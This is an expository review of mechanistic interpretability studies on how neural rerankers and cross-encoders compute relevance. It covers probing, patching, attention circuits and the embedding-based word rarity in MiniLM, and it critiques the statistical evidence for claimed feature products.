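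To test whether the results held for other kinds of text, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the probing on scientific documents and on duplicate questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, with 200 queries each. Results for three of the models were similar to the earlier ones. In RankLlama2-13b, probes could recover document length and the sum and mean of TF on MS MARCO but not on the new data, which the team takes as a sign that the model overfitted during fine-tuning. But R² also depends on how much a feature varies. An average squared error of 25 gives an R² of 0.75 if the feature's variance is 100, but only 0.17 if it is 30. Documents of more uniform length could therefore lower the score without any change in the model.

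### Sums, products and powers

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for groups of features. They trained probes for sums and products of the share of query words covered (C), the mean length-normalised TF (F) and the variance of TF-IDF (V), in pairs and all together. In the last layer, the probes' scores were high on average for all these combinations. Probes for the square and cube of C + F + V also scored well in both RankLlama2 models. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned some power of the sum.

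The result for sums follows from the results for single features. If w₁·x + c₁ predicts C from the activation x, and w₂·x + c₂ predicts F, then

(w₁ + w₂)·x + (c₁ + c₂)

predicts C + F. This works even if the model never brings the two features together. The sum may also be mostly one feature. C can't exceed 1, and F is usually a small fraction. If the standard deviations of C, F and V were 0.2, 0.02 and 5, and the features were independent, V would account for 99.8% of the sum's variance. A probe for the sum would then be little more than a probe for V, unless the researcher had put the features on the same scale.

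Products look like better evidence, because no weighted sum of two features equals their product. But a weighted sum can come very close. Let X and Y be independent features with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and write X = 1 + u and Y = 1 + v. Then

XY = 1 + u + v + uv

The variables u and v each have a variance of 0.04, while their product uv has a variance of only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The linear prediction X + Y − 1 leaves out only uv, so it explains 0.08 of a total variance of 0.0816, or 98%. If X and Y are both 1.2, for example, it predicts 1.40 instead of 1.44.

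The same applies to powers. If X is normally distributed, a linear function of X explains 98% of the variance of X² and 93% of the variance of X³. These shares fall as the features vary more relative to their mean:

| Standard deviation (mean 1) | Product of two features | Square of one | Cube of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 60% |

An R² of 0.9 for a product probe would be unremarkable in the first row, but in the last row it would show that the probe had found something the separate features can't supply. A researcher could find out which case applies to C, F and V by fitting their product with a weighted sum of the three features. This baseline needs only the calculated features, not the language model, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't report it.

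A better test is to probe only for what the single features leave unexplained:

1. On the training queries, fit the product C × F as a weighted sum of C and F plus a constant.
2. Subtract the fit from the product. In the example above, the remainder is uv.
3. Train a probe to predict this remainder from the activations, and test it on queries that were not used for training.

The separate test is needed because the remainder can be tiny. If the probes for C and F each miss 5% of the variance, those errors could easily exceed the 2% that distinguishes a product from a sum. For the square and cube of C + F + V, the researcher would subtract the best weighted sum of C, F and V in the same way.

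If the probe predicts the remainder, the activations contain more than the sum of the two features, as they also do when a linear probe can detect "exactly one of the two". This doesn't show that the model uses a product. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and many may apply a nonlinear function to a mixture of C and F. A probe could add up their outputs to approximate a product that no later layer uses. Running the same test on the model before fine-tuning would at least show whether the remainder became easier to decode as the model learned to rank.

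### Whether the probed neurons affect the ranking

Chowdhury and colleagues checked their results with a gradient-based method. In the last layer of both RankLlama2 models, they selected the neurons that matched a probed feature with an R² above 0.85. They then estimated how much groups of these neurons contributed to the ranking, using integrated gradients to approximate Shapley values for changes in NDCG. The groups were at or above the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases for the 7b model and 84 of 100 for the 13b model, compared with about five expected for randomly chosen groups.

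The probes seem to have picked out neurons that matter for ranking. But the attributions are for neurons, not individual features, so if a neuron represents both query coverage and topical similarity, its attribution doesn't show which of them affected the ranking.

The check also doesn't help with products. The score is a weighted sum, so the neurons' contributions to it add, apart from normalisation. Any other interaction between ranking features has to occur earlier in the model.

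### Relevance computed in stages

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, studied the earlier layers by patching. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any fine-tuning for ranking. The prompt contained a document and a query and asked whether the document answered the query. The clean prompt had a relevant document and the corrupted prompt an irrelevant one. The measure was the difference D between the logits of "yes" and "no":

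effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean answer. Averaged over 100 MS MARCO queries, the largest effects were at the document and query in early layers, at the instruction in middle layers, and at the final token from about layer 15 of 32. Patching the attention output at the final token in layer 15 had an effect of 0.35. The pattern was similar for a second type of prompt, which asked whether one document was more relevant than another, and for a second dataset and two other models.

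Liu and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts information from the document and query, then processes it according to the instruction, and finally produces the answer. Patching the document positions in early layers has a large effect, which is unsurprising because patching all of them in the first layer nearly replaces the irrelevant document with the relevant one. The later stages are more informative. A few heads in layers 8 to 10 seem to carry information from the document to the query, although the strongest effect was only about 0.1. One head in the last layer directly promotes "yes" or "no".

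Liu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. The test was to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, with chance at an F1 score of about 0.5:

| Heads replaced | F1 score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | – |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 20 with the largest effects at the document | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.13 |
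| 20 at the final token | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| All four sets | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Losing fewer than a tenth of its 1,024 heads was enough to destroy the model's performance. The four separate drops add up to 0.60, more than the joint drop of 0.44. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would the lower limit of the scale, because a score already at chance cannot fall much further.

These interventions show that certain heads matter, but not which ranking features they carry. Swapping one whole document for another changes the topic and wording as well as the word counts, so the patches can't isolate the effect of TF or IDF.

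Two studies from 2026 also find that signals of relevance are weak in early layers. Bernardelle and colleagues trained linear probes on the final token's activation to predict human relevance judgments. In six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the probes usually did best in middle-to-late or late layers. They measured agreement with the human judgments using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.35 and the model's own answers scored 0.19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model's answers did slightly better than the probes, at 0.38 compared with 0.35.

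Bernardelle and colleagues interpret such gaps as relevance information that the model encodes but that doesn't show in its output. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they learn from human labels and can correct for a model whose grades are too high. Aya-Expanse-8B, for example, gave the highest grade to 37% of documents, whereas people gave it to 5.7%. *RankSteer* (2026) tries to close a similar gap in rerankers by steering, with one direction for the information that the output layer uses and another for evidence that it leaves out.

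Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Relevance Emerges*, ranked documents by the attention from the query's tokens to each document, using one layer at a time. To remove biases that don't depend on the query, they subtracted the attention each document received when the query was "N/A". Rankings were best near the middle of the model, around layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Using four middle layers instead of all layers raised the average NDCG@10 on nine datasets from 0.449 to 0.473 for Qwen3-4B, but only from 0.481 to 0.483 for Llama. Attention therefore seems to work best at somewhat earlier layers than the probes do. This would fit the staged account if the model compares the query with the document in the middle layers and then collects the result at the final token.

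### Attention to rare and matching words

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) connects interventions with named ranking features, focusing on attention in RankLlama2-7b. *How Relevance Emerges* (2025) had found that fine-tuning only the attention layers improved rerankers more than fine-tuning only the MLP layers.

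Perlman and colleagues returned the attention weights in chosen layers to their values before fine-tuning and kept the fine-tuned MLP layers. This measures what fine-tuning added to a layer, whereas an ordinary ablation removes everything the layer does. They used 50 queries, each with one relevant document and 99 random ones. Complete fine-tuning raised NDCG from 0.20 to 0.91. Keeping the fine-tuned attention weights in only six consecutive layers between layers 10 and 18 still raised it by more than 0.4.

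They then measured how fine-tuning changed the share of attention that went to certain pairs of tokens. For every window of six layers, they compared this change with the effect on NDCG of keeping or omitting the window's fine-tuned attention weights:

| Attention to | Correlation when keeping the window | Correlation when omitting it |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| Rare words | 0.92 | −0.89 |
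| Query words, from the document | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| Matching query words, from the document | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| Rare matching query words, from rare document words | 0.88 | −0.94 |

Perlman and colleagues suggest that the reranker relies on rare words shared by the query and the document, much as BM25 does. But the combined categories predict the effect on NDCG only about as well as rarity alone. "Rare" is also a broad category, because it includes all but roughly the 180 most frequent words. The windows also overlap heavily, so any kind of attention that increases mainly in the middle layers will show a high correlation. Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational and leave causal tests to later work.

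A head could give rare matching words its highest attention scores without any interaction between rarity and matching, by adding one fixed amount for rarity and another for matching. To test for an interaction, a researcher could apply the interaction formula to the head's average attention scores, before the softmax, for query words that are rare and matching, only rare, only matching, and neither.

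## How a cross-encoder combines term matching with word rarity

Perlman and colleagues' correlations suggest that a reranker relies on rare words shared by the query and the document, but they don't show how it combines rarity with matching. In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced that combination through individual attention heads in a much smaller cross-encoder. They concluded that the model computes something close to BM25, except that related words also count as matches. If they are right, the model multiplies how well a query word matches the document by how rare the word is.

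### A term-frequency signal in a bi-encoder

The method grew out of *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024), a study of TAS-B. This bi-encoder has six layers of 12 heads each and takes a document's vector from a special classification token at the start of the text. The researchers wrote pairs of documents that differ only in how often a query word occurs. For the query "average snowfall nyc", one copy of a document ends with an extra "snowfall" and the other ends with a filler word such as "a", which keeps the lengths equal. They then patched activations from the higher-scoring copy into the run on the lower-scoring one.

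In the early layers, patches had the most effect at the positions of the repeated word. By the last two layers, the effect had moved to the classification token. Patching four heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8, where the first number is the layer, counting from 0) restored more than the full difference. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mainly to its other occurrences in the document. Ablating the four heads made the rankings clearly worse.

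The heads strongly affected the most relevant 10% of documents for each query and had almost no effect on the least relevant 10%. This looks like an interaction between term frequency and other evidence of relevance, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the other evidence separately. They selected the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when they edited the documents. As they point out, this selection favours rare words, so the results can't be used to compare rare words with common ones.

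*Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) reproduced most of the key experiments and found some of the same mechanisms in Spanish and Chinese. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) extended the method to documents that repeat a query word several times, where each extra occurrence should add less to the score.

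A bi-encoder processes the document without the query, so its heads can detect that "snowfall" occurs twice in the document, but not whether the query contains it. Tracing how a model matches query words therefore requires a cross-encoder.

### Paired documents and path patching

Lu and colleagues chose a version of MiniLM trained to rank web passages, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Its input consists of a classification token, the query, a separator and the document. A small classifier turns the final activation of the classification token into a relevance score. They wrote paired documents for most parts of BM25:

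| Property | Original document | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | "Quebec is a small city in Canada." | Add "Quebec." |
| Related words | "Quebec is a small city in Canada." | Add "Toronto." |
| Diminishing returns | "It is in Canada. It is fun." | Replace "It" with "Quebec", one sentence at a time |
| Document length | "Quebec is in Canada." | Add sentences on unrelated subjects |

They had no such pairs for rarity, which they studied by editing the model instead.

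Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including whatever passes through later heads. Path patching, which Tang and colleagues also used, measures the effect of one component (the sender) through one chosen later component (the receiver). Lu and colleagues' version takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original document and save every activation.
2. Run it on the changed document and save every activation.
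3. Run it on the original document again, but give the sender its output from run 2. Freeze everything else at its values from run 1, except the receiver, and save the receiver's new activation.
4. Run it on the original document with the receiver's new activation in place, and measure the change in the score.

Suppose the extra "Quebec" changes a head's output, and this change adds 1 to the score directly and 2 through a later head. Ordinary patching of the first head gives the total effect, 3. Path patching gives 1 when the receiver is the final score and 2 when it is the later head. Lu and colleagues started with the final score as the receiver and found the heads with the largest direct effects on it. They then made those heads the next receivers and continued backwards until they reached the embeddings.

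### From matching words to a relevance score

In the order in which the model runs, the circuit they found has three groups of heads. For the query "Where is Wellesley" and the document "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts", it works like this:

1. **Matching:** In 13 heads spread over layers 0 to 8, each query word attends to the same word in the document and, more weakly, to related words. "Wellesley" attends strongly to "Wellesley" and a little to "college". The total attention from a query word to the document serves as a soft count of its matches.
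2. **Sharing:** In heads 8.10 and 9.11, all the query words attend mainly to the one or two rarest among them. "Where" and "is" therefore pick up part of the matching signal for "Wellesley".
3. **Scoring:** In heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10, the classification token attends to the query words and collects their matching signals.

Path patching had almost the same effect on the final score whether the added words were query words or related words, with a correlation of 0.99 across heads. The model therefore seems to use the same heads for both kinds of match, though the scoring heads changed the score more for exact matches.

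Two tests support the description of the matching heads. The heads' attention from query words to document words correlated with the similarity of the words' embeddings at 0.50 on average, compared with 0.13 for other heads. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 13 matching heads with their averages, the mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. For documents with an added related word, it fell from −2.0 to −4.6. The scores clearly depend on these heads. However, Lu and colleagues report no comparison with 13 other heads, and a large drop would also occur if the matching heads did more than count matches.

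The soft count levels off as a word is repeated. In most matching heads, attention to a query word in the document rose sharply with its first occurrence and only slightly after that. The softmax makes this almost inevitable. If each of n matching tokens has an exponentiated score of m, and all other tokens together have a total of r, the attention on the matches is

nm / (nm + r) = n / (n + r/m)

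This has the same form as BM25's TF / (TF + k). Extra irrelevant words increase r, which lowers the attention on the matches, much as BM25 corrects for document length.

It is unclear whether the real heads correct for length. The main text of *Pathway to Relevance* reports that attention falls as irrelevant sentences are added, but its appendix reports that attention rises for both matching and non-matching words, even as the relevance score falls. Lu and colleagues suggest in the appendix that the attention mixes several signals, which the model separates later, but they don't show where.

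Rarity and matching could interact in the scoring heads, because a head multiplies the values it copies by its attention weights. In head 10.1, the weight on a query word rises with the word's rarity, and the value carries the word's matching signal. Path patching supports this account, since the matching heads affect the scoring heads through the scoring heads' value vectors and have hardly any effect through their query vectors, which help determine where the scoring heads attend.

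In three of the four heads, attention correlates strongly with the rarity of the query words. An earlier version of the study, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), reports correlations of 0.88 for head 10.1 and about 0.8 for 10.4 and 10.7, but only 0.21 for 10.10, which attends mostly to common words. For the circuit as a whole to give rare words more weight, head 10.1 has to count for more in the final score than head 10.10. Lu and colleagues suggest that the heads' output matrices produce this difference, but they didn't measure it.

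The attention weights also sum to 1, so a word's weight depends on the rest of the query. "Wellesley" would get less weight in "Wellesley Massachusetts" than in "where is Wellesley", whereas its IDF in BM25 is the same in both. Unlike the cross-encoder, BM25 has no sharing step, because it treats query words independently.

### Word rarity in the embedding matrix

Since a cross-encoder can't count how many documents contain a word, it has to learn which words are rare during training. Lu and colleagues looked for this information in the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector of each of the model's 30,522 tokens. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

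W = σ₀u₀v₀ᵀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + …

Here v₀ is a direction in activation space, and u₀ contains one number per token that determines how much of that direction the token's vector contains. These numbers had a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' IDF in MS MARCO, the model's training data. The largest component of the embeddings therefore reflects rarity, with lower values for rarer words, although the correlation leaves about half of the variance in IDF unexplained.

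Lu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these numbers by editing them for one query word at a time. They compared the documents "computer computer computer" and "science science science" for the query "computer science department number". Editing "computer" to look rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's, and editing it to look more common had the opposite effect. The trend reversed slightly at some edit strengths. The classification token's attention to the edited word in head 10.1 changed in the same direction as the score, as the proposed circuit predicts.

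This experiment comes close to measuring the interaction directly. It varies whether "computer" looks rare and whether the document contains it, which gives the four scores used in the interaction formula. If the effects of rarity and matching were additive, the edit would change both documents' scores equally. The matching document's score changes more, which amounts to a positive interaction.

But the edit changes the embedding of "computer" wherever the word occurs. With the first document, it alters one token in the query and three in the document, while with the second it alters only the one in the query. The larger effect could therefore come from the altered document tokens, which the matching heads also read. Editing only the query's token would remove this difference. Limiting that edit to the scoring heads' attention computation would also show whether the effect passes through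 those heads, as proposed.

Lu and colleagues also tested the edit on more natural documents, into which they inserted offensive words. They kept the 17,537 cases in which the insertion raised the relevance score. After they lowered the importance of the inserted word, the model ranked the altered document below the original in 80% of these cases. In one setting, which scaled the word's value by a factor of 1,200, ranking quality fell by only 1.4%. Such a large change takes the embedding far outside its normal range, so this result is better evidence that the edit is useful than that the model normally weighs words this way.

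### What the product adds

To test the whole account, Lu and colleagues replaced the model with a formula that predicts its score from the parts of the circuit. For query word i, let Rᵢ be its value in u₀ with the sign reversed, so that rarer words tend to have higher values. Let Mᵢ be its matching score, a weighted sum over the 13 heads of its attention to the document. Then

score ≈ constant + Σᵢ (aᵢRᵢ + bᵢMᵢ + cᵢRᵢMᵢ)

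They fitted the coefficients to the model's scores by linear regression. The last term is the interaction between rarity and matching.

Lu and colleagues' illustration of the circuit gives "where", "is" and "Wellesley" rarities of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.69. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a match counts as 1, that only exact matches count, and that all the coefficients are 1. The table compares the document about Wellesley with an irrelevant one, "This is where the bus stops":

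| Query word | Rarity | Match in the Wellesley document | Product | Match in the bus document | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| is | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Wellesley | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.77 | 2 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.08 |

Without the product, both documents score 0.77 + 2 = 2.77. With it, the Wellesley document scores 3.48 and the bus document 2.85. The rarity term by itself can't change the ranking, because every document is compared with the same query and so gets the same 0.77. Rarity can change the order only by changing how much each match adds to the score.

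The fitted formula can avoid this, however, because its coefficients can differ by position in the query. If the last word of a three-word query is usually the rarest, the regression can learn a larger coefficient for matches in that position. If the values of b are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and there is no product term, the matches add 0.8 for the Wellesley document and 0.2 for the bus document. This puts the documents in the right order without using the rarity of "Wellesley", but the same coefficients would put the bus document first for the query "Wellesley is where".

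### How well the formula predicts the model

On MS MARCO queries of limited length, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's scores on held-out examples. BM25, with its two constants tuned, reached 0.42. Lu and colleagues then tested the formula on 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 other datasets:

| Median result | Formula | BM25 | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
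| Correlation with the model's scores | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with the model's ranking | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

These results suggest that the circuit carries much of the information behind the model's scores. However, the comparison with BM25 favors the formula, which uses the model's own attention weights and has coefficients fitted to the model's scores, while BM25 uses only word counts. The documents were also the ten that BM25 had ranked highest for each query, so their BM25 scores probably vary less than a random sample's would, which tends to lower any correlation with them.

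For the test on other datasets, Lu and colleagues fitted a new formula for each query length, using 80% of the new data and testing on the rest. The form of the equation carries over to these datasets, but the test doesn't show that one set of coefficients works everywhere.

Although the formula's scores agreed with the model's, its median NDCG@10 on these documents was lower than BM25's. The model itself had the same median as BM25, 0.50, and a slightly lower mean, 0.51 compared with 0.53. Each query had only ten candidates, all already selected by BM25, which left little room for improvement.

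A more serious gap is that Lu and colleagues don't test the formula without the product term. Their baselines, BM25 and random features, can't show how much the product contributes. A formula with only the separate rarity and matching terms might do nearly as well, especially with separate coefficients for each position. The correlation of 0.82 is therefore much stronger evidence for including rarity and matching than for the claim that the model multiplies them.

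A few extra regressions on the same data would help to settle this:

1. Fit the formula with rarity and matching but without their product, and then with it.
2. Fit it again with the product, but shuffle the rarity values among the words in the product term. This has the same number of coefficients, so it shows how much of any improvement comes from extra flexibility.
3. Use the same coefficients for every position, so that word order can't stand in for rarity.
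4. Compare the versions on held-out queries, and measure how well each predicts the differences between documents for the same query.

Even if the product improved the predictions, other parts of the model could be responsible. Lu and colleagues focused on attention heads and left the MLP layers for later work. MLP layers had little effect on what reaches the matching heads, but they could still combine rarity and matching later in the model. Path patching to the final score would miss a combination that passes from a head through an MLP layer, because the third run freezes that layer. Lu and colleagues list the MLP layers, other attention heads and knowledge from pre-training as possible reasons why the formula doesn't match the model more closely.

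### The same model and two larger ones

In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied the same MiniLM model with different methods. They also examined two larger cross-encoders, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large, and used datasets from several fields. They used integrated gradients to estimate each head's importance, comparing relevant with irrelevant passages. Eight of MiniLM's ten most important heads were among Lu and colleagues' 13 matching heads. Ten heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include about one matching head. None of the ten came from the sharing or scoring groups, so this agreement supports only Lu and colleagues' account of the matching stage.

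Vast and colleagues learned masks that block as much attention as possible while preserving the model's scores. In MiniLM, the remaining attention moved information mostly to the query tokens in layers 8 and 9, and from the query tokens to the classification token in the last few layers. This fits a circuit that collects matching signals at the query words before scoring them.

The two MonoBERT models also have heads that match query words with document words, but their final stage differs. The classification token receives information from both the query and the document, and MonoBERT-large continues to process that information there over several layers. A formula that takes all its inputs from the query words might therefore fit these models less well.

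Vast and colleagues also found signs that MiniLM detects evidence against relevance. Some of its heads attend more between the query and the document when the document is irrelevant, and none of these heads belongs to Lu and colleagues' circuit. In a separate test, they blocked all attention except from the classification token to itself. The predicted relevance of an unrelated document rose as they increased this remaining attention weight, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two. They suggest that the model scores a document as relevant unless it detects a mismatch. The test used only one query and one document, and blocking nearly all attention made the activations far from normal.

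They didn't repeat the path patching, edit the rarity values or refit the formula. Their results make the matching heads more credible but don't test whether MiniLM multiplies matching by rarity.
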